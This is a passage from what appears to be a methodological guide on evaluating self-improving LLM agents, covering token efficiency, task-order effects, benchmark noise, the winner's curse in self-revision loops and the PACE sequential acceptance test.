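| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but by the third run OpenClaw needed more than 17 times as many tokens. Jiang and colleagues calculate the saving as:

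saving = (tokens in the first run − tokens in the third) / tokens in the first run

GenericAgent saved 68%. It also used fewer tokens on the variants than on its first run, so it had learned more than the answers to particular tasks.

The researchers use "pseudo-evolution" to describe an agent that keeps completing tasks without becoming more efficient or more reliable, and they apply the term to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's average token use fell by 41%, but they base their judgment on the typical change per task, which was close to zero. A few tasks with high token use probably account for most of the fall in the average. A test with unrelated tasks in between provides better evidence. After those tasks, OpenClaw's typical token use on a variant rose by 22%, while GenericAgent's fell by 29%.

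Codex cut its token use by only 10%, but it started with the lowest use and had little left to save, as the researchers point out. The experiment has no comparison run with memory turned off. The researchers also report only one success rate for the whole sequence, so readers can't tell whether an agent used fewer tokens because it gave up sooner. Several of the researchers helped develop GenericAgent.

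An evaluator should report both tokens and cost, because using more tokens doesn't always cost more. In Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5 used more tokens per episode in Claude Code than in OpenCode (710,000 against 540,000) but cost about a quarter as much (an estimated $0.65 against $2.57). Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and the two harnesses reuse text differently.

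Memory can also increase the number of tokens an agent uses. ACE puts its entire playbook into every prompt, so its prompts grow as it learns. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), ACE used about 32 times as many tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified as OMCE, the paper's own method.

An evaluator can also measure how quickly an agent learns. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of research on transfer between tasks, describes a measure called time to threshold, which is how long an agent takes to reach a set score. In the opening example, the agent reaches a threshold of 50 in its third episode but drops to 45 in the fourth, so an evaluator may want to require two scores in a row at or above the threshold.

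The evaluator also has to decide whether to count the time an agent spent on earlier tasks. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores that time, from strong transfer, which includes it. Suppose a frozen agent with no practice needs six attempts to reach a score of 50, and an agent with ten practice episodes needs two. The practiced agent is four attempts faster under weak transfer but six slower under strong transfer, because its practice episodes are counted.

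Sometimes a score is too narrow to show everything an agent is learning. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested agents on Outer Wilds, a game in which the world resets every 22 minutes and only knowledge carries over. It measured the agents' progress, their answers to 164 questions about the game world, and whether evidence from their own play supported those answers. One agent uncovered no new clues in the game's log after its third episode, but it kept reaching new places and answering more questions correctly. More than half of the newly correct answers rested only on evidence from earlier episodes. The clue count alone would have suggested that the agent had stopped learning.

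### How ceilings and task difficulty bend a curve

A curve that flattens may mean that the agent has stopped learning or that the tasks have become too easy for it. Suppose an agent's ability grows by the same amount after every episode, and its chance of success follows the S-shaped curve common in test theory. Its success rates could look like this:

| Tasks | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
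| Easy | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Average of both | 26% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 74% |

Learning seems to slow down on the easy tasks and accelerate on the hard ones, so a researcher who tested only the hard tasks might claim that the agent's improvements compound. The average curve is almost straight. All three curves come from the same steady growth in ability. *CurveShift* (2026) makes a related point about successive AI models. A simple model in which ability rises is enough to produce the pattern that researchers have often reported, in which gains move toward harder tasks.

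Learning curves are not straight, so a measured slope depends on the number of episodes it covers. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), three models practiced competition mathematics for 50 rounds. On one set of problems, performance improved by an average of 16.7% in the first 20 rounds (about 0.8% per round) and 2.2% in the next 30 (less than 0.1% per round). Two agents' slopes are therefore comparable only over the same number of episodes.

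When each episode brings new tasks, unequal difficulty can also make a learning agent look as if it is forgetting. Suppose the tasks get harder over five episodes, and a frozen agent scores 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 while a learning agent scores 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40. The learning agent's scores have a slope of −5 points per episode, but its gain over the frozen agent is 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, a slope of +5. Evaluators should therefore plot the gain for each episode next to the raw scores.

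In Learn2Play Bench's reshuffled games, Opus 5 had a learning gain of −6.3 points without memory and 14.3 with raw history. If the later situations were harder, 14.3 understates the benefit of memory, and the difference of 20.6 points is the better estimate. But Kimi K3 improved slightly without memory in the same games, so part of Opus 5's decline may be chance.

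## Deciding the order and mixture of tasks

A frozen agent starts every task in the same state, so the order of the tasks should make no difference to its score. A learning agent carries something from each task into the next. A wrong rule saved on task 3 of 100 can affect 97 later tasks, while the same rule saved on task 90 can affect only ten. An evaluator who runs the tasks in a single order has therefore measured the gain for that order only.

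*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rule of this kind in the memories of agents working on WebArena. When the map website failed to load, an agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method. The earlier the method entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it on later tasks.

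They also tested the effect of task order directly by running two memory methods with GPT-5-mini on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a related suite that includes images. They ran the methods three times in the default order and three times in each of two shuffled orders. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Suite and method | Frozen agent | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
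| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order and lost about 4.5 when the tasks were shuffled. The default order follows the task numbers, and low-numbered tasks tend to be easier, perhaps because the suite's writers began with simple ones. An agent that starts with easy tasks collects successes to learn from before it reaches the hard ones. When Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer more information, including the grading rules, ReasoningBank recovered 2.9 points in the first shuffled order but still scored below the frozen agent.

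Easy-to-hard order doesn't explain everything, since ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled. The table also uses one frozen agent score for all three orders, which is fair only if each website returns to the same state after every task. An evaluator can check this by running the frozen agent in a shuffled order too. If its score changes more than it does between reruns in the same order, earlier tasks are probably changing the environment for later ones.

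Some agents are much less sensitive to task order. In *EASE* (2026), a skill-writing agent went through the same 120 ALFWorld tasks in six orders, and its success rate stayed between 54.2% and 57.5%, a difference of four tasks. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) reports that a new order changed the result on one task in 80, although the agent was solving every task in two of the three suites, so only the third had room for improvement. That agent rates its skills by counting successes and failures, so the same counts give the same rating in any order. But early results determine which skills the agent changes, and those changes affect whether it succeeds later. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found that the results of simple memory methods varied a good deal between easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy sequences, while its own method did well in both. An evaluator can't assume from these results that order will be harmless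 for another agent or suite.

### AgentStream: one set of tasks in three arrangements

Mixing domains raises a further question of order, because an agent can finish one kind of work before starting the next or switch back and forth. *AgentStream* takes 50 tasks from each of six fixed suites and presents the same 300 tasks in three arrangements:

- **Isolated:** a separate copy of the agent works through each suite, and nothing passes between suites.
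- **Sequential:** one agent works through the suites one after another and keeps its memory throughout.
- **Interleaved:** one agent gets all 300 tasks shuffled together.

The suites are AppWorld (everyday apps), BFCL (function calls), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents), HLE (expert academic questions), SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and Tau2 (customer service for a telecom company). The researchers tested five learning methods with three models. The agents never saw correct answers or official scores, so they had to learn from what happened during a task and from their own judgment of it. Each combination of method and model ran three times, each time with a different shuffle that kept the tasks within each suite in the same order.

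Averaged over the five methods, the scores in percent were:

| Model | Frozen agent | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 64.8 |

Each arrangement had 45 runs (three models, five methods and three shuffles). The learning agent scored below the frozen agent in 11 of the isolated runs, 16 of the sequential ones and 17 of the interleaved ones, or about a third of all runs.

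Gemini 3.1 Pro, the middle model by frozen score, gained the most, an average of 2.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.2 and GPT-5.4 lost 0.6. *AgentStream* suggests that a weak model fails too often to collect useful experience, while a strong one has less left to learn. This is plausible, but the three models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides strength.

The frozen scores are also a weak point because each seems to come from a single run. They are identical for all three shuffles, and outside AppWorld they are all even percentages, as one run of 50 tasks would produce. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini scored 34.0% when frozen and averaged 44.4% with the learning methods. That suite accounts for about 1.7 of Gemini's 2.4 points, so an unlucky frozen run there could explain much of its lead.

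The arrangements mattered more for individual methods than for the overall averages. These are the gains over the frozen agent in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

| Method | What the agent keeps | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | A playbook, all of it in every prompt | 2.3 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| Harness revision | A rewritten prompt, skills and memory | 1.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
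| A-Mem | Linked notes, retrieved when relevant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons, retrieved when relevant | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| AutoSkill | Skills, retrieved when relevant | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With Claude Opus 4.7, ACE scored 67.0% in isolation and 61.9% with interleaved tasks, against 63.9% for the frozen agent. An evaluator who ran only the isolated arrangement would have reported a gain of 3.1 points, and one who ran only the interleaved arrangement would have reported a loss of 2.0. *AgentStream* attributes the contrast to how the methods use experience. ACE gives the model its advice for every domain at once, while the last three methods in the table retrieve only what seems relevant. However, ACE did as well in the sequential arrangement as in isolation, even though its playbook also filled up with advice from other domains there, so mixed advice can't fully explain the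 contrast.

The three shuffles sometimes gave very different results. With GPT-5.4 and A-Mem, the isolated Tau2 scores were 12%, 54% and 84%. Their average is 50%, the same as the frozen agent's score, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that memory had no effect. With Claude Opus 4.7 and harness revision, two of the sequential Tau2 scores were 94% and 42%.

These spreads can't be attributed to order, because each order was run only once and models also vary between identical runs. The AppWorld scores provide a check on that variation, because AppWorld comes first in the sequential arrangement. The agent starts it with an empty memory and meets its tasks in the same order as in isolation, so the two AppWorld runs are the same experiment. Some pairs of scores agree closely, but in one shuffle Gemini with harness revision scored 36.0% in isolation and 43.0% in sequence. A 7-point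 difference on one suite can therefore arise without any change in order.

The comparison between the two mixed arrangements is uncertain for the same reason. Interleaving beat the sequential arrangement in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and method, but a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 15 about 15% of the time. The researchers also used only one sequence of suites, with Tau2 always last. If an agent did badly on Tau2, the cause could be the customer service tasks themselves, their position at the end, or the software tasks just before them.

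### PATH-Bench: histories that should help or interfere

Random shuffles show how much results vary with order, but not which earlier tasks made scores rise or fall. Yang and colleagues designed PATH-Bench to control the agent's history. They began with a small experiment in which four memory systems worked through the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two orders, with three runs of each. When the order changed, Clin fell from first place to last by average score, and AWM rose from second to first.

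Rankings can change this much even when task order has no real effect. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained neural networks to predict traffic on four kinds of road. Two orders that differed only in their last two tasks gave exactly opposite rankings of four training methods. The researchers traced the reversal mainly to random variation on the first task, which both orders shared. Clin's fall could have a similar cause, and ranks alone don't show how far apart the four systems were.

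The main part of PATH-Bench uses 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 tool-use tasks from WildToolBench. To find out which tasks help which, Yang and colleagues gave a model one task as a worked example just before another task:

effect of task A on task B = score on B after seeing A − score on B with no example

Task A's effect on task B can differ from B's effect on A, so the researchers measured all 14,280 ordered pairs in each suite. Three models each voted on whether A helped B, hindered it or made no difference, based on the average of five runs. If at least two agreed, the pair received that label. If all three disagreed, the researchers left the pair out when they built histories from these labels.

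About 86% of the programming pairs and 84% of the tool-use pairs received a label, but three voters choosing at random among three options would produce a majority 78% of the time. A second check is more convincing. Putting 3 to 12 supposedly helpful programming tasks before a target task raised the score by 8.8 to 13.7 points on average. Supposedly harmful tasks lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points, and random tasks raised it by 0.1 to 3.9. The researchers ran this check with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also one of the voters, so the labels may be less reliable for other models.

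They used these labels to build the long sequences described in the previous section. The agent first practices on five helpful tasks. It then works through 100 more tasks and takes the test again after every 6 to 12 of them, but never learns from the test itself. In a helpful history, 70% of those 100 tasks are expected to help with the test, and in an interfering history, 70% are expected to hinder it. Each suite had 50 sequences for each type of history, and each agent ran every sequence five times, for a total of 1,000 long runs.

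All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each cell below gives the average score on all tasks in percent, then forward transfer and forgetting on the test task in percentage points.

| Agent | Programming, helpful | Programming, interfering | Tool use, helpful | Tool use, interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.2 | 67.7 | 42.8 | 43.0 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | 70.0 / 0.7 / 11.5 | 67.4 / 5.1 / 18.1 | 45.5 / −1.5 / 4.9 | 45.3 / −3.1 / 4.6 |
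| HippoRAG-v2 | 70.5 / 4.6 / 5.3 | 67.9 / 7.0 / 16.2 | 41.7 / −2.6 / 3.9 | 41.7 / −0.5 / 3.7 |
| Clin | 68.9 / 3.2 / 10.1 | 67.1 / 7.0 / 16.2 | 46.3 / 0.7 / 2.6 | 46.4 / −0.6 / 2.3 |
| AWM | 65.6 / −4.7 / 8.5 | 62.0 / −8.4 / 12.5 | 42.9 / 0.0 / 2.7 | 42.8 / 2.0 / 1.8 |
| SimpleMem | 69.0 / 1.4 / 7.9 | 66.4 / 5.8 / 12.7 | 46.2 / 0.1 / 3.3 | 46.2 / −0.6 / 2.8 |
| MemRL | 71.0 / 0.8 / 9.0 | 68.9 / 5.4 / 10.6 | 44.4 / −3.4 / 5.7 | 44.8 / −5.3 / 4.6 |
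| AutoSkill | 73.9 / 6.7 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 6.7 / 7.9 | 42.4 / −5.1 / 4.7 | 42.7 / −3.9 / 4.0 |
| SkillClaw | 70.8 / −1.9 / 8.0 | 69.5 / −4.7 / 11.1 | 41.1 / −0.8 / 3.3 | 40.9 / −1.2 / 3.7 |

The learning agents scored below the memory-free model in 15 of the 32 comparisons. Only MemRL, which rates stored experiences by how useful they have been, beat that model in all four columns, but it still had negative transfer on the tool-use tests. AutoSkill was the best agent at programming but fell slightly below the memory-free model on tool use. Clin, which stores general rules, showed the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that detailed records suit single-step programming tasks and that general rules suit longer conversations.

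In the interfering programming histories, HippoRAG-v2, Clin and BGE-M3 RAG all showed positive transfer but also heavy forgetting. They still did better on the test than they had with no experience, but they lost much of what they had gained from the first five helpful tasks.

In the programming columns, several agents unexpectedly show more transfer after interfering histories than after helpful ones. The relation between the measures in the previous section suggests why. HippoRAG-v2 gained 17 points from practice in the interfering sequences and nothing in the helpful ones, although the first five tasks were supposed to help in both. The researchers sampled the sequences for each type of history separately, so the test tasks were probably not equally easy to improve on, and the agents with interfering histories had more to forget.

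A smaller experiment avoids this problem by using the same test tasks in every condition. The agent takes the test three times, with five tasks between one test and the next. Each group of five is either entirely helpful or entirely harmful. Helpful tasks raised the next test score for all eight agents when they came first. Harmful tasks lowered it for four, with the largest drop (14.7 points) for BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves similar past records without filtering them. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, and five lost part of their gain when harmful tasks followed helpful ones. The latest tasks seem to matter most, so the score on a test at the end of a sequence partly depends on which tasks came just before it.

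### Choosing the orders, placing the tests and reporting the results

The claim determines which arrangement to use:

| Claim | Arrangement | How to choose the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets better at one kind of work | Isolated | Several random orders |
| The agent gets better at a mixed workload | Interleaved | Several random mixtures, or the order of real requests |
| The agent keeps old skills when it moves to new work | Sequential | Each domain takes each position equally often |
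| Certain earlier tasks help or interfere | Controlled histories | Same test tasks after each kind of history |

Evaluators should randomize task order by default when nobody knows the order in which tasks will arrive. If a company has a log of past requests, they should also test the logged order, because real requests often come in clusters. Easy-to-hard order is a legitimate way to train an agent if its users can provide the same order. In that case, evaluators should state the order when they claim a gain, and compare it with a shuffled order to measure how much the gain depends on it.

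The choice of first domain can dominate the results of a sequential test. Li and colleagues ran all 24 orders of the four tasks in their traffic experiment, and which task came first accounted for 90% to 99% of the effect of order on two main measures. An untrained network could not learn the smallest task, which also had the most distinctive traffic speeds, so either property or both could be the reason. The effect may be smaller for agents, because a language model doesn't start untrained. Rotating six domains gives six orders in which each domain comes first once, but domain B then directly follows domain A in five of them. A balanced design, in which every domain directly follows every other exactly once, also needs only six orders.

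Six is also a sensible minimum for random orders. If learning has no effect, the gain in each order is as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance that all K gains have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)ᴷ. That is 25% for three orders, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. With fewer than six orders, a test based on these signs can't reach the usual 5% threshold, even if there is a gain in every order. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on a series of biomedical tasks, uses eight random orders and compares methods within each order, so that a difficult order counts equally against all of them.

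If the budget allows a fixed number of runs, new orders are usually worth more than repeats of old ones. With K orders and R runs of each:

variance of the average score = variance between orders / K + variance between runs / (K × R)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between orders and 3 between runs of the same order. Twelve runs then give a standard error of 1.4 points if each uses a different order, 1.8 if six orders are each run twice, and 2.5 if three orders are each run four times. But an evaluator who never repeats an order can't separate the two kinds of variation, which is the problem with the AgentStream results. A good compromise is to run six to eight orders and repeat two or three of them. Every comparison arm with a memory should use the same orders.

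The evaluator should give the repeated test tasks before the agent has any experience, after its first related practice, and then at regular intervals. In a sequential test, the evaluator should also give them at every change of domain. Each time, the evaluator should test a copy of the agent and then discard the copy. Several test tasks per domain are better than one, and a frozen agent should take them just as often to show how much the scores vary by chance.

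Testing only once after a change can be misleading. When Lin and colleagues reversed a rule in their trading benchmark, SkillOpt went from 0.03 above the baseline to 0.56 below it after one episode with the new rule, then to 0.44 above it after two. SkillBoost went from 0.28 below the baseline to 0.38 above it, then to the baseline itself. SkillBoost would look better on the first test and SkillOpt on the second, though neither change was statistically reliable. To support a claim of lasting improvement, a final test should come after a stretch of unrelated work, because recent tasks affect results so strongly.

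Results should include the gain in every order as well as the average. If the gains in six orders are 6, 5, 7, −2, 5 and 3 points, the report should give the average of 4, the range from −2 to 7, and the fact that the learning agent did worse than the frozen agent in one order. If that order was the only one that began with the hardest domain, starting there may have caused the loss, and the evaluator should test this with new orders that also begin with that domain. Leaving out the bad order, or presenting the best one as the main result, would make variation between orders look like a gain.

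## Telling a real gain from noise and selection

A gain that appears in every task order can still be too small for the suite to measure reliably. If an agent's success rate over n tasks is p, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

AgentBench has 300 database tasks, 50 household tasks and 20 card game tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard errors are 2.9, 7.1 and 11.2 percentage points respectively, although the card game figure is only a rough guide because that environment gives partial credit. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an agent that solves 25 of the 50 household tasks could have a true success rate between about 36% and 64%.

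If the learning agent and the frozen agent took separate sets of 300 tasks, both scores would contribute sampling error, and the standard error of the gain would be √2 × 2.9 = 4.1 points. The gain would then need to be at least about 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Comparing the agents task by task

When both agents take the same tasks, neither can get an easier set, and a paired comparison makes use of this. For each task, the evaluator records whether the two agents had different outcomes. If q is the share of tasks on which they differ and d is the gain, with one test per task, then:

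standard error of the gain = √((q − d²) / n)

Suppose out of 300 tasks, the learning agent alone solves 38 and the frozen agent alone solves 22. The gain is 16 tasks, or 5.3 points. The agents differ on 20% of the tasks, so the standard error is 2.6 points, and the gain is about 2.1 standard errors. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 4.1 points, which would make the gain only 1.3 standard errors.

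Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing and averaging help across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score near 50% have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can rule out chance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

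Averaging repeated tests reduces one of two sources of error, the variation in an agent's results on the same task. It doesn't reduce the other, which is variation in the gain from task to task, so a different set of equally good tasks would still have given a different result. In paired comparisons, Wang usually found more variation between repeated tests than between tasks, so repeating tests is often worthwhile. Variation between tasks matters for a claim about an ability in general, but not if a company wants an agent only for the 50 jobs in its test.

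A learning agent adds variation between whole learning runs, because two copies that start out identical can learn different things. With L learning runs, n tasks and R tests of each finished agent on each task, a rough formula is:

variance of the average gain = V(runs) / L + V(tasks) / n + V(tests) / (n × L × R)

Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points between learning runs, 30 points between tasks and 45 points between repeated tests of one task, and the suite has 100 tasks. One learning run tested once gives a standard error of 6.2 points. Testing the resulting agent four times lowers it to 4.8 points, while using four learning runs, each tested once, lowers it to 4.0 points.

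### How useless changes produce a rising score

Selection can make an agent appear to improve even when no change helps. Chen and colleagues work out a simple case, the null loop, in which an improver proposes 99 changes that have no effect on the agent's ability. The loop scores the initial agent and each proposal once on the development set and keeps any proposal that beats the best score so far.

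The latest of i scores is the highest with probability 1/i. The loop therefore accepts 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2 changes on average. Its final score is the highest of 100 draws. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the highest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true score:

expected false gain = 2.51 × s

If the agent solves each of 60 development tasks on half of its runs, s is 6.5 points and the false gain is about 16 points. In the logs, the agent would appear to rise from 50% to 66% through about four accepted improvements. A test on tasks not used for selection would on average show no change. The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.54s for 10 candidates to 3.24s for 1,000.

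This result assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for every candidate. In practice, all the candidates take the same tasks, and many outcomes hardly vary. An agent that always solves the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 30 also scores 50%, but a useless change would leave its score exactly the same and the false gain would be zero. Most suites fall between these extremes. An evaluator can estimate s from two tests of an unchanged agent, using the share of tasks whose outcome flips:

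s = √(share of flipped outcomes / (2 × number of tasks))

If 10% of outcomes flip on 60 tasks, s is 2.9 points and the false gain after 100 draws is about 7 points. Real proposals differ in quality, later ones respond to earlier results, and some loops require a minimum improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not an upper limit on the false gain.

### Retesting systems that revise their own memory

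*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in real loops that revise memory systems. These systems extract facts from long conversations, store them and retrieve them to answer questions. Among these loops, EvolveMem tunes the retrieval settings. ARC, an automated research agent, edits settings and, in some versions, prompts. MemPro rewrites its own memory program, and GEPA rewrites prompts.

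The researchers retested each loop's selected version three times without changing anything, and ran each whole loop four times from the same starting version. The table gives the results on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. A step counts as within noise if it changed the score by less than twice the standard deviation of the differences between tests of an unchanged version. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the held-out gain over the four runs.

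| Loop | Outcomes that flip | Accepted steps within noise | Development gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 2.7% | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8.2 | 9.5 ± 0.9 |
| ARC, original version | 2.7% | 21 of 31 (68%) | 10.8 | 10.5 ± 0.7 |
| ARC, also edits prompts | 2.4% | 9 of 16 (56%) | 6.6 | 7.2 ± 4.9 |
| MemPro | 8.7% | 22 of 23 (96%) | 16.2 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| GEPA | 10.8% | 15 of 17 (88%) | 5.7 | 0.2 ± 1.0 |

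A step within noise may still be a real improvement, but testing each version only once can't show whether it is. EvolveMem's steps add up to a solid held-out gain, even though half of them were individually too small to distinguish from noise. MemPro's development gain was about four times its held-out gain, and GEPA's held-out gain was close to zero.

The list of failures is even less stable than the score. When the researchers retested three of MemPro's starting versions, 39 of the 117 wrong answers became right and 22 of the 345 right answers became wrong. The score moved by only 3.7 points, but an improver that read the first list would have tried to fix many failures that went away on the retest. Lowering the sampling temperature to zero did not help, since two tests still disagreed on 15.4% of outcomes and five calls with an identical prompt returned five different outputs.

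Fang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each revision repaired and how many right answers it broke. On average, EvolveMem's early revisions repaired the answers to 5.0% of the questions and broke 2.4%, while its later revisions repaired 2.9% and broke 3.3%. Later revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired in 16 of 18 combinations of loop and benchmark. This seems to happen mainly because each edit changes something that every question uses, such as a retrieval setting. In the revisions that Fang and colleagues examined most closely, 427 of 499 newly broken answers were to questions whose retrieved text the edit had changed.

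Many repairs were also noise. In one MemPro run, the researchers tested each version three times. For only 4 of the 98 repairs they examined from the later rounds, the old version failed all three tests and the new version passed all three.

They then added three remedies to MemPro. The improver sees which failures recur in repeated tests, a separate session tries to narrow any revision that breaks answers, and the loop accepts a revision only if its confirmed repairs sufficiently outnumber its confirmed new failures. The acceptance rule is:

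(repairs − new failures) / √(repairs + new failures) ≥ 1

Four repairs and one new failure give 1.3, so the loop accepts the revision. Five repairs and four new failures give 0.3, so the loop rejects the revision even though the score rose.

With all three remedies, development accuracy reached 92.3%, compared with 86.7% for the original loop. Held-out accuracy rose 3.5 points over the starting version, slightly less than the original loop's 3.8. In a later comparison with five runs of each, the remedies gained 4.8 points and the original loop 3.2, but the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). A more promising result is that the remedies' held-out gains varied less between runs in both comparisons. However, in the first comparison the remedies used 375 million tokens in one run, nearly three times as many as the original. The researchers also tried a simpler change in one run.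 They doubled the development set to 308 questions and tested on it repeatedly, and the original loop gained nearly 6 points on held-out questions.

### The winner's curse

When a loop picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score is likely to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied it with Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote up to four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang measured true progress on 600 held-out items. They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the runs and ran each condition eight times.

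The table shows results for loops that accept any increase in score, with 16, 64 and 256 selection items in that order. The task in TREC is to classify questions, in Banking77 to sort customers' messages, and in GSM8K to solve school math problems. The last column is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, in points.

| Model size and task | Held-out gain | Selection score above held-out accuracy |
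|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, a loop with 16 items would have recorded a 12.5-point improvement while the model got slightly worse on held-out messages. More selection items also led to better instructions on TREC, but not reliably on the other tasks.

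Unlike in the null loop, most proposals in these experiments did harm. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. A simple formula gives the part of a winner's lead over the average of its batch that is likely to be real:

real share = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of noise)

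If true differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points and noise has a standard deviation of 6, true differences account for 9 / (9 + 36) = 20% of the variance in scores. A candidate that scores 10 points above its batch average is then probably only about 2 points better than that average. With 16 items, Hu and Tang found that this share ranged from 1% to 51%.

Published optimizers have the same problem. The researchers gave GEPA 16 validation items and started it from the best program it had already found. Its validation scores then rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but its held-out scores rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points. This gap affects the scores GEPA uses for selection, not its published results, which come from separate test sets.

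### Deciding whether to keep a change

A loop can protect itself by asking for stronger evidence before it accepts a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that treats evidence as winnings in a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each proposed change.
2. Run the current agent and the changed agent on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go to the next task.
3. If only the changed agent succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the current agent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
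4. Accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
5. Reject the change if the tasks run out first.

If the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, so expected wealth stays at 1. If the change does harm, expected wealth falls. Wealth that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This 5% limit holds whenever the loop stops, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the evaluator checks after every task and stops at the first good result.

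Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. With one loss among them, the change needs ten wins.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models whose prompts were revised by a separate language model, with 40 development problems and 120 fresh problems to check each decision. In one experiment, the only large improvement available was to remove a harmful instruction from the starting prompt. A loop that accepted any increase in score made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the fresh problems. PACE only removed the harmful instruction, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, the loop still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points. PACE made at most 0.3 changes per run on average, and scores stayed about the same.

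PACE can miss improvements. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14. The loop that accepted any increase gained all 18, although 17% of its changes were harmful.

Smaller improvements are even harder to detect because PACE's bet is fixed. Suppose a change wins 60 of every 100 tasks on which the agents differ. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the wealth is 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰ = 0.03, so PACE will usually reject this real improvement however many tasks it has. A change has to win about 63% of these tasks before the wealth tends to grow. With a smaller bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after a win or 0.8 after a loss, the wealth for the same change would reach 20 after about 90 wins and 60 losses. If the agents differ on a fifth of the tasks, that takes about 750 tasks.

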